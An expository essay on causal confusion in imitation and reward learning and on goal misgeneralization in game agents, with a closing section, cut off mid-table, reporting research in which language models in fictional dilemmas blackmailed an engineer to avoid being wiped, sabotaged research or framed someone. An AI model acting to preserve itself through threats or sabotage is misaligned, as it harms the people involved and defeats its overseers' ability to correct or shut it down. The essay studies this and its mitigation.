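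De Haan and colleagues produced the effect deliberately in five simple tasks by showing the imitator the expert's previous action. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the imitator that saw the number predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than one that didn't, but it scored lower when it played. Testing a learner on more recordings of the same expert therefore can't expose the mistake.

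### Finding out what the driver responds to

Suppose each observation has three features: the road ahead, the brake light and the radio. Each may or may not be a cause of the driver's actions, which gives eight possible causal graphs, or 2ⁿ for n features. De Haan and colleagues train a single network to contain a policy for every graph. At each training step, they pick a graph at random, blank out the features that it doesn't include as causes, and train the network to predict the driver's action from the remaining features and a list of the missing ones.

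They then narrow these down in one of two ways. The first is to ask the expert what she would do in the situations where the policies disagree most. If a pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is off, you can tell from her answer which policies depend on the light. The second is to let the policies act and record the total reward from each run. Either way, the program estimates how much each feature helps, so it can concentrate on the promising graphs instead of trying them all.

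Trial runs worked best. They identified the right causes within tens of runs in two tasks, one where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill and one with a hopping robot. An adversarial imitation method needed about 1,500 runs to do as well with the robot. Asking the expert also identified the right causes in both tasks, with far fewer questions than a standard method that relies on expert answers. Trial runs fully undid the damage from the extra number in Pong and another Atari game, and reduced it in a third. Asking the expert didn't help in any of the three games.

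Statistics on the recordings alone would not have been enough to identify what caused the expert's actions. In the hill-climbing task, the current situation follows almost entirely from the previous situation and action. Once de Haan and colleagues had accounted for those, no feature helped much in predicting the expert's next action, and the irrelevant feature helped slightly more than the two real causes.

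The trial runs require someone who can already score each run, which is a drawback when the aim is to learn what people want. Even a complete list of an action's causes doesn't reveal its purpose. A pedestrian in the road causes a driver to brake whether the driver cares about the pedestrian or about staying out of prison. The cues for a habit are causes too. An experiment that moved habitual popcorn eaters between a cinema and a meeting room would correctly find that the room affects how much they eat. But a learner with a perfect causal model of these people would keep serving them stale popcorn at the cinema, because the model wouldn't show whether they wanted it.

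### One rule for every setting

If nobody can run experiments, differences between settings may partly replace them. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, look for sets of features from which one formula predicts an outcome equally well in every setting. The outcome's direct causes form such a set, as long as nothing that differs between the settings interferes with the outcome itself. Other sets may also pass this test, so the method identifies as causes only the features that appear in every passing set. If the settings are identical, too many sets pass for the method to single out the causes. The observer doesn't need to know what changed between the settings, which helps when the data come from people's lives.

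Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, extend the idea to data such as images, where the learner has to discover the relevant features for itself. One of their examples fits the driving case if we replace the brake light with a gauge that shows how hard the driver is braking:

hazard = random number with variance v

braking = hazard + random number with variance v

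gauge = braking + random number with variance 1

The variance v is 10 in one setting and 20 in the other. These are the best formulas for predicting the braking:

| Features used | Setting with v = 10 | Setting with v = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 1 × hazard | 1 × hazard |
| Gauge | 0.95 × gauge | 0.98 × gauge |
| Both | 0.09 × hazard + 0.91 × gauge | 0.05 × hazard + 0.95 × gauge |

Ordinary training would use both features and rely mostly on the gauge. In the first setting, this gives an average squared error of 0.9, compared with 10 from using the hazard alone. But only the formula based on the hazard is the same in both settings and still works if the gauge breaks.

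Invariant risk minimization looks for features, and a predictor that uses them, that solve this problem:

minimize the sum of the predictor's errors over all settings, provided that no other predictor using the same features would do better in any one setting

This is hard to compute, so in practice Arjovsky and colleagues minimize

sum over settings of [error + λ × (slope of the error)²]

The slope measures how fast the error in that setting would change if all the predictions were scaled up or down a little. If the slope is zero, scaling them slightly would bring no improvement there. λ sets how much the slope matters compared with accuracy. A predictor that always predicts zero has a slope of zero, but it makes large errors, so the first term normally rules it out.

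"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its method on images of handwritten digits. The task is to say whether a digit is below five, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so nobody could reliably do better than 75% from the shapes alone. The digits are also coloured, and the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training setting, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test. Ordinary training got 87.4% of the training images and 17.1% of the test images right, while invariant risk minimization got 70.8% and 66.9%.

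### Settings that are too few or too alike

The coloured digits had only one misleading feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses the case of several, assuming unlimited data from every setting. When the observations are a linear mixture of the features, the method finds the right predictor if there are more settings than misleading features. If there aren't, its solution relies on misleading features, and a predictor that uses only those features may even have a lower training error than the right one.

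Without linearity, the guarantee no longer holds. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictor nearly satisfies the practical objective and gives almost the same answers as the right one in training, but behaves like one from ordinary training once the new setting is different enough. If the misleading correlations are reversed there, it is almost always wrong. The proof doesn't show that training will usually find such a predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple case in which the method selects an invariant predictor that does worse in new settings. It also notes that with limited data, a truly invariant predictor may not look invariant.

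Splitting one dataset at random doesn't create different settings, since both halves follow the same pattern. Splitting it by an arbitrary variable can create new misleading correlations. As with the rank condition for learning a reward from several settings, the settings have to differ in the right ways, and people's lives rarely include enough of these differences. Each student who transferred to Texas A&M was observed in two settings, but far more than two things changed with the move. The methods also require that nothing interferes with the outcome itself, which here is the student's choice. The move violated this requirement because it changed how students made their choices, by breaking habits and altering intentions.

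### Copying people across settings

*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) applies invariance to imitation using only recordings of an expert. The method splits each observation into a part shared by all settings and a part specific to each setting. Another program predicts the setting from the shared part, and training adjusts that part until the predictions fail. The two parts must together predict the next observation, and neither may contain information about the other. The imitator chooses its actions from the shared part and is penalized for drifting into situations the expert did not visit.

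In one test, Bica and colleagues used hospital records to predict when clinicians would put intensive-care patients on a ventilator. They added artificial features to the data in two training settings and a test setting, each with 2,000 patients. These features agreed with the clinicians' decision 10% of the time in one training setting, 20% in the other and 80% in the test setting. Their imitator matched 85.5% of the test decisions, compared with 78.3% for plain copying and 79.4% for the best of the other methods. It also did better in four control tasks and games, including one in which the training images were tilted 10 degrees to either side and the test images were upright. Adding the penalty from invariant risk minimization to existing imitation methods generally didn't help.

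The hospital figures measure agreement with clinicians, so an imitator that copied their bad habits would score well. The method also assumes that the settings differ only in ways that don't affect the expert's choices, such as the lighting in a room. This assumption helps remove distractions, but it excludes the settings that reveal the most about purposes. Swapping the commuter's roads was informative because she cares where a road leads.

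Bica and colleagues also assume that the recordings include everything that affects the expert's choices. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, drop this assumption. In their example, airline staff take account of seasonal demand, which the records leave out, when they set the profit margin on tickets. Operating costs also affect prices, but the staff don't know the current costs when they set the margin. An imitator that sees only past prices could mistake the effect of costs for part of the staff's strategy.

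Their solution uses older records. Suppose a change in costs has an effect for at most k steps. Records older than that can't be related to the current costs, but they still help predict the current situation. The program therefore learns to predict the last k steps from older records, and trains the imitator on these predictions instead of on what actually happened. The older records also contain clues about demand.

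In a simulation of this example, ordinary copying did little better than acting at random. A method that dealt only with the costs did better, and the new method came closest to the expert. Its advantage shrank as the effects lasted longer, and almost disappeared at 20 steps. The results were similar for three simulated robots whose target speed only the expert knew.

The method assumes that the hidden disturbance is added to the chosen action and fades within a known time. Shao and colleagues say these conditions can't generally be verified. Habits don't fade like this. If a manager has added 5% to every fare for years because her predecessor did, the older records contain the same habit, and the imitator will learn it as part of her strategy.

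### Rewards that several experts share

Invariance can also apply to the reward itself. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024), the "settings" are experts who do the same task in different ways. The method adds the penalty from invariant risk minimization to IRL to find a reward that explains all the experts' demonstrations.

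In one experiment, three groups of experts crossed a grid between opposite corners by different paths, and one path had far more demonstrations than the others. Ordinary IRL overfitted these demonstrations and partly failed to recover a meaningful reward. With the penalty, the learned reward took account of all three paths. That reward would be more useful if an obstacle were later put in the way.

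Ovinnikov and colleagues also learned rewards for five simulated robots, using AIRL, the adversarial method designed to keep shaping out of the reward. They then changed the robots' body mass and trained new policies on the learned rewards. The table shows how these policies scored on the true reward. The smoothness penalty is a standard way to stop a network from overfitting and has nothing to do with causes.

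| Robot | AIRL alone | With smoothness penalty | With invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty beat AIRL alone on every robot. But on three of them, the smoothness penalty brought most or all of the gain, so much of the benefit may come from preventing overfitting in general. AIRL alone may also have underperformed because Ovinnikov and colleagues trained it with soft actor-critic, which other researchers blame for some of AIRL's poor transfer. Ovinnikov and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot, which would be difficult for a helper that couldn't check its results against the true reward. The demonstrations differed because of random noise in the robots' movements,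 so the experiment didn't test whether the method can separate a shared goal from personal preferences.

Even if it can, the method treats whatever the experts share as the goal and the rest as a distraction. That makes sense for teaching a robot to walk, but a helper that works for one person needs to know the preferences that only she has.

### Reward models that rely on the wrong feature

Learning from people's comparisons doesn't prevent causal confusion. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. A program compared whole attempts by their true reward, so no comparison depended on a guess about where a clip might lead.

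| Task | New comparisons judged correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the bad behaviour higher than the good, so the fault lay in the rewards, not in the training that followed. In the feeding task, most attempts had brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned that moving the spoon further in that direction was better, even past the mouth, so the robot moved it behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the robot learned to spin.

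Removing irrelevant features such as speed made a large difference in the reaching task. It didn't help in the feeding task, because the spoon's position is relevant and the model had only learned its effect incorrectly. More accurate reward models weren't reliably better, and some that got 99.5% of the validation comparisons right led to worse behaviour than others that got 98.5%.

In another version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model. The model learned to reward bringing the spoon close to the mouth, and the robot did this while spilling the food. The robot succeeded 4% of the time, while a robot with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward. The reward model treated a means as the end because the real end was missing from its data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024)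 calls such mistakes "reward confusion" and notes that causal confusion can lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal instead of just failing.

### What stays the same need not be the end

It is tempting to conclude that whatever stays the same in every setting is what a person really wants. But a person's behaviour, the causes of her behaviour and her reward can each change while the other two stay the same, as the commuter shows:

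| What happens | Same behaviour? | Same causes of behaviour? | Same reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to be at the office, and the roads are swapped | No, she switches to the tunnel | Yes, she takes whichever road leads there | Yes |
| She still wants to be at the office, but taking the bridge becomes a habit | Yes | No, stepping out of the door is now enough | Yes |
| She takes the bridge from habit, and stops caring about the office | Yes | Yes | No |

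A learner that looks for constant behaviour will tend to find habits, because people with a purpose change their behaviour when it stops serving that purpose. A learner that looks for constant causes can learn what the commuter responds to, but would miss that she no longer cares about the office.

Some terminal preferences show only in certain places. Suppose a woman loves skiing and has lived in three towns, only one of which gets snow. A learner that kept only what she did everywhere would discard the skiing. The rule "she skis when there is snow" holds in all three towns, but two of them provide no evidence for it. To find out whether she skied mainly to spend time with a friend, the learner would need to see another snowy winter without the friend.

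Money presents the opposite problem, because people seek it almost everywhere but mostly for what it buys. Suppose someone chooses between jobs that pay in coins, and each meal she can buy is worth 1 to her. If a coin buys one meal in every town, a reward for coins explains her choices as well as a reward for meals, however many towns the learner sees. If a coin buys only half a meal in one town, an extra coin is worth 0.5 to her there and 1 elsewhere. A meal is worth 1 everywhere, so an invariance method with price data can reject the reward for coins and keep the reward for meals.

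The meals may also be a means. She may eat them for pleasure or only to stay healthy, and a difference in prices can't show which. To find out, the learner would need a setting where the connection between meals and health is different, and she would have to know about the difference. Invariance can reveal that something is a means only if the settings differ in what it leads to. For example, a learner that has seen only towns where a coin buys one meal might keep collecting coins for her after the government withdraws them.

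## Game agents that learn the wrong goal

A program that infers a reward from behaviour may infer the wrong one. A reinforcement learning agent can also learn the wrong goal, even when its designers supply a correct reward. If two goals call for the same behaviour in every training level, both earn the same reward there, so the agent may learn the one that works only in those levels.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in agents trained with neural networks. They define it as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in a new setting because it still acts competently but appears to pursue a different reward. An agent that gets stuck or walks into an enemy has lost its skills, which is a more ordinary failure. A badly written reward is also a different problem, because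 an agent may earn plenty of it while doing something nobody wanted. A misgeneralizing agent earns little reward even though the reward is right.

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that must hold for this to happen:

- The training levels are varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over. Otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves, which fall apart in a new level.
- There is a proxy goal, which goes together with the true goal in training but comes apart from it in the new setting.

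Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, but that doesn't make the failure certain. Much depends on which goal is easier to learn. A proxy has an advantage if the agent can recognise it from simpler features or if it comes up more often than the true goal.

### Collecting keys that open nothing

In the game Keys and Chests, an agent moves through a maze, collecting keys in its inventory and using them to open chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward. Keys earn nothing by themselves. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

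Suppose a training maze has 5 keys and 10 chests. Every key can open a chest, so an agent that mainly pursued keys, and opened chests as it came across them, would do about as well as one that pursued only chests. In a test maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, half of the keys are useless, but the trained agents still collected all 10 keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent left a chest unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

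The detour for useless keys only slightly reduces the agent's discounted reward. Langosco and colleagues used a discount of 0.999 per step, so 50 wasted steps reduce the value of the last chest by about 5%. Chasing the inventory display is much worse, because the agent never gets the chest.

Only chests earned a reward, though a reward model that also credited keys would produce similar hoarding. In training, keys were valuable because they led to chests, so the agent learned to go for keys. It kept doing so when they no longer led anywhere. Allport's banker likewise still loved the sea after he stopped earning his living on it. A helper should respect the banker's love of the sea, but the agent's pursuit of keys was an error because its designers wanted it to open chests.

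Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe another case of an agent pursuing a means after it has stopped being useful. Their agent moves around a grid, earning 1 point for each apple it eats and losing 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, each of which destroys one monster. They trained one agent in episodes of 25 steps, so short that monsters were nearly always present, and tested it in episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters but went on collecting shields, and so ate fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. It had earned rewards for apples throughout training, but never for shields. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps, which sometimes ran out of monsters during training, behaved almost exactly like one trained in episodes of 200.

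After the monsters had gone, the agent trained on short episodes behaved in a way that lay somewhere between wanting shields all the time and wanting them only for protection. Shah and colleagues describe these as two ends of a spectrum of goals, all of which fit the training episodes well.

### The moved coin

CoinRun is a game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end in training, next to a wall. When they then moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

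The agents still picked up many coins, because a coin is often in their path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.5%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and not get stuck. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind the agent.

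When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 levels in their usual training set of 100,000), agents were much more likely to go for it in the test. Placing it at random in more levels helped further.

Moving the coin shows that the agent isn't heading for it, but not what the agent is heading for. It might be trying to reach the end wall or just to keep moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable.

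| | Heads for the coin | Heads for the wall | Keeps moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training level | goes to the right-hand end | goes to the right-hand end | goes to the right-hand end |
| Coin moved | goes to the coin | goes to the right-hand end | goes to the right-hand end |
| Permeable wall | goes to the coin | stops at the wall | goes through the wall |

The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and went through it every time.

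Each agent consists of a policy network and a value network, which share some layers. The value network estimates how good each situation is, and training uses its estimates to judge which of the policy's actions turned out well. Langosco and colleagues compared the estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the permeable levels, the estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall, so a policy that followed the estimates would have stopped there. The policy had learned to move right, although the estimates used to train it had come to depend on the wall.

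Langosco and colleagues describe these as two different proxy goals. That wording is a little strong for the value estimate, which would be high next to the wall even if the wall were only a means or a landmark. But the disagreement between the value estimate and the policy matters in practice, because even if designers trained a value estimate that was right everywhere, the policy could still have learned something else.

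### Colour, shape and earlier goals

The right behavior is obvious in CoinRun, but not in some other tests. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. The training reward was equally compatible with wanting yellow things and wanting lines.

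Agents don't always favour colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects that combined one of three colours with one of four shapes. Twelve agents had a single goal, and 96 learned a first goal and then a second. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, and found that shape generally mattered more than colour. The difference from the earlier result may come from the particular objects, since a thin line may be harder to recognise than a cross, or from other details of the training. Either way, a designer can't rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will learn.

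The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, using the method used to rate chess players. They then tested the scores on pairs of objects they had not used to calculate them, and correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of those pairs. Training did not require this consistency, because agents had only one goal object at a time.

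Agents also kept favouring features of their first goal after learning a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent favoured that feature more strongly and learned less about what was new in the second goal. Brown and Young explain this with a model that scores an object by adding the scores for its colour and shape. Training raises the scores of the current goal's features until the sum reaches a target.

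In a simplified version, all features are equally easy to learn and the target score is 2. An agent first learns to find red diamonds, so red and diamond each get a score of 1. Then it learns to find red crosses. Red already supplies 1 of the 2 points, and training splits the missing point equally between red and cross, which brings red to 1.5 and cross to 0.5. A red diamond now scores 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, and a red cross scores 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. Offered both, the agent would choose the red diamond, its earlier goal, more often than the red cross it had just learned to find.

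The full model lets some features be learned faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. It predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages even when Brown and Young had fitted it only to agents trained in a single stage. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the order explains only a small part of what the agents preferred.

### Training on the levels that expose a proxy

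If 2% of levels can make such a difference, a designer might try to find those levels automatically and train on them more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies when this works.

They sort levels by comparing a true goal with a proxy goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. If the goals are "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner", a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest way to one is the shortest way to the other. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than some amount C. Moving the cheese away from the corner usually produces a distinguishing level. An agent risks learning the wrong goal when distinguishing levels make up a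 small share of its training levels, α, and a larger share of the levels it faces in use, β.

Ordinary training only approximately maximizes the average reward over the training levels. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy within ε of the best average. The first theorem states that if α is no larger than ε, training might find a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere and, in use, falls short of the best average by more than β × C.

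Suppose 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and ε is 0.02. An agent that always goes to the corner loses nothing in 99% of levels and at most 1 in the rest, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best. That is less than ε, so training might well stop there. But if every level in use is distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same agent will lose more than 0.5 on average. The theorem shows that ordinary training can end with such an agent, but not how often it will.

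The alternative is to look at regret:

regret in a level = best possible reward in that level − reward the agent gets

During training, a second program, called the adversary, chooses levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to reduce its regret there. The aim is minimax regret, the lowest possible regret under the worst choice of levels. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner until the agent learns to look for it.

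By the second theorem, any policy within ε of minimax regret also gets within ε of the best average reward in deployment, whatever mixture of the available levels it meets. This holds because the agent can see the whole level, so some policy acts perfectly in every level and minimax regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε under the worst mixture of levels, and so under every other mixture. If the agent can't see everything that matters, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee is weaker.

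The adversary looks for high regret rather than just low reward so that it avoids unsolvable mazes. If walls cut off the cheese, the mouse can't get any reward, but it has no regret either, since no policy could have done better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary look for low reward instead, usually about 80% of the mazes it stored were unsolvable, and the agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

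### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three mazes of 13 by 13 squares, modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In the second, they encoded the dish six times in what the agent sees, to make it easier to learn about than the cheese. The last column gives the rough share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed before agents pursued the true goal.

| Grid world | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
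|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | cheese in the top left corner | cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | cheese and dish together | cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, agents still did well in most training levels but pursued the proxy in the levels that distinguished it from the intended goal. In CoinRun, a share of two per cent helped a great deal, so the share a designer needs depends on the task.

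The regret-based methods keep a store of 4,096 levels and replay those where they estimate the agent's regret to be highest. The simpler method can store only levels that the usual training mixture produces. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels, so one useful maze can lead to many similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. In the two cheese worlds, training took about twice as long as usual because the program also had to play candidate levels.

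Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible reward. In these small mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate that reward exactly, although for Keys and Chests this meant comparing 21,600 orders in which the mouse might collect things. With exact regret, ACCEL worked in all three worlds for every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

Designers of realistic systems usually can't calculate the best possible reward. The practical method estimates it from the highest reward that the agent has ever earned in that level:

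estimated regret = highest reward so far − average reward now

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Suppose a mouse spends so long collecting keys that it always opens only one of three chests in a distinguishing level. Ignoring the discount, its true regret is about 2, but its highest reward so far and its average reward are both 1, so its estimated regret is 0. In a level with many chests, the same mouse might open two on average and three on a lucky run, for an estimated regret of 1. The adversary would then choose the second level, although the first exposes the hoarding. With few chests, the mouse is unlikely to earn a high reward by accident, so a mistake it always makes doesn't show up in the estimate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility made this worse by giving it more ways to follow the wrong estimates.

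The approach also assumes that training can produce distinguishing levels, though the designers don't have to know what the proxy is or which levels expose it. When no training level was distinguishing, ACCEL succeeded if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner and failed if they couldn't. Training a robot or a program that deals with people this way would require a simulator that includes situations its designers may never have thought of.

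The other assumption is that the reward is correct in those levels. This is easy to ensure when the goal is cheese. In the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, somebody first has to decide which of the two the agent should pursue, and that choice can't be made by searching for high regret. The assumption is hardest to meet when the purpose is to learn what people want, because nobody has a correct reward to start with.

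Armstrong and colleagues try to do without a reward in the new levels. Their program used the start of 50 CoinRun levels with moved coins to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person then looked at a typical image for each and chose between them. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both candidates, with no human input, got it in 65.4%. The company they work for keeps the method secret, so other researchers can't tell how well it would find the right candidates in a more complex game.

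### Goals or learned responses?

In the video game Pong, the computer opponent's paddle always follows the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that an agent can learn to place its own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The paper describes this as pursuing a side-goal, but we could just as naturally say that the agent has no particular goal and responds to the wrong cue. The agents in CoinRun and Keys and Chests can also be described either way.

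Shah and colleagues avoid the question by counting a system as having a goal if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that goal, whether or not anything inside it represents the goal. They also require that the system could quickly learn to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, since otherwise it may just lack the skill.

Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical test to estimate how likely it is that a path came from an agent pursuing some goal rather than from a "device", a simple rule that maps observations to actions. On a grid of 20 by 20 squares, the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent, and 7% for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. But the researchers wrote these paths by hand instead of taking them from trained networks, and the calculation is too slow for large problems. The devices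 could also respond only to the type of square in front of them. A trained network can respond to far more, so the test could rule out these devices without showing that the network has a goal.

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) gives an example in which learned responses are the better explanation. An agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It can remember the signal, but soon it doesn't need to, because it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple and can choose the goal from its position. Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path to the other. Agents that had been doing well often went to the wrong goal.

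The agent had learned to go to the purple goal whenever it was on the lower path, though someone who saw only the icy maze might think it wanted to reach purple after a green signal. This is close to a habit in people, with the agent's position as the cue. Designers can't find every proxy by inspecting the training levels. In CoinRun, the researchers had put the coin by the wall, but here the agent created the misleading pattern itself by always taking the same two paths.

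The best evidence for something more like a goal comes from inside a network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right of the maze. At a layer about halfway through the network, they found 11 groups of numbers that track where the cheese is. When they changed just one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the place that number represented. A memorised sequence of moves can't be redirected like this. The rest of the network can apparently find a route to a place it is given, as we would expect if the agent had a goal.

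Yet this network had more than one goal. Mini and colleagues tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three measures of distance, they could predict its choice 82.4% of the time. Even after allowing for the length of the walk, they found that the agent was more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line. They could redirect the agent to some places but not others, and this was harder the further the target lay from the path to the top right corner.

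The consistent choices in Brown and Young's experiment also don't show whether an agent wants some objects more than others or is more strongly attracted to some colours and shapes. Brown and Young's model adds separate scores for colour and shape, which fits the second explanation at least as well.

A set of learned responses, some of them flexible enough to find a new route, explains the results better than a single goal does. An agent whose goal was to collect keys should have no use for pictures of keys it already has, but one that responds to the sight of a key might well go after them. Several learned responses would also more easily explain why the agent with the shields was only partly mistaken about them. A goal is still a useful summary of what an agent will do in levels much like those already tested, but it is a poor guide to stranger levels, where the responses may lead toward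 different outcomes.

This also affects how much designers can trust an agent that seems to have been corrected. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took agents trained on Cheese in the Corner and moved the cheese to each of 122 squares in the same maze. With better training methods or more distinguishing levels, the agents generally found it in more places. But some still had blind spots where they failed to get the cheese despite doing well elsewhere in the maze.

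## Language models trained on one kind of situation

Designers can test whether a game agent has learned the wrong goal by moving the coin and watching where the agent goes. A language model is harder to test. If it has learned to behave well in one kind of conversation, it may have learned a value that it will act on anywhere, or only a way of responding to conversations of that kind. Developers cannot train a chatbot on every situation it will meet, so which of these it learned determines how it behaves in most of them.

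Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into this problem in 2025, when it put models from several developers into fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's emails learns that a man called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Models often threatened to expose him unless he called off the wipe. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In a longer report on the same work, also called *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out where this behaviour came from and what kind of training would stop it.

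### Good behaviour that depended on the surroundings

Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model could only talk with a user. In the blackmail test, the model works by itself and has tools, such as one for sending emails. Kutasov and colleagues think that the safety training didn't carry over to this kind of situation, and that the model fell back on what it had learned earlier from predicting ordinary text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines.

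One of their experiments changed only the name of an AI in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. A value shouldn't depend on a name, so the model's good behavior looks more like the cinema-goers' popcorn habit, which disappeared in a meeting room. But the model also misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, so the change of name explains only part of the problem.

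In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions to ordinary safety-training chats. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were useless for answering them. Training on a mixture that included these chats improved behaviour in the dilemmas somewhat faster than training on plain chats alone. The model can't have learned to use tools responsibly from these chats, because it had no reason to use any. More likely, good behaviour became less closely tied to plain conversation, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool descriptions from that of the new instructions.

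### Showing the right action and giving the reasons

The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4, which had finished its initial training on text before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so that text can't have mentioned them. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when a scenario gave it the chance. The average rate across the three was 22%.

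The researchers began with training that closely resembled the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI refused the unethical option, and trained the model on those. This lowered the rate only to 15%.

Next, the researchers kept the same kind of scenario but changed how they produced the responses. Claude wrote them with an extra instruction, for example to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, which the researchers deleted before training. The AI in these transcripts also turned the opportunity down, but spent more time explaining why. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

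In the last set of chats, the user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to cut more of the network's capacity without human approval. Claude explains the risks but declines to name a figure, because the people responsible for the grid should decide. A small set of these chats worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas. The amounts below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

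| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
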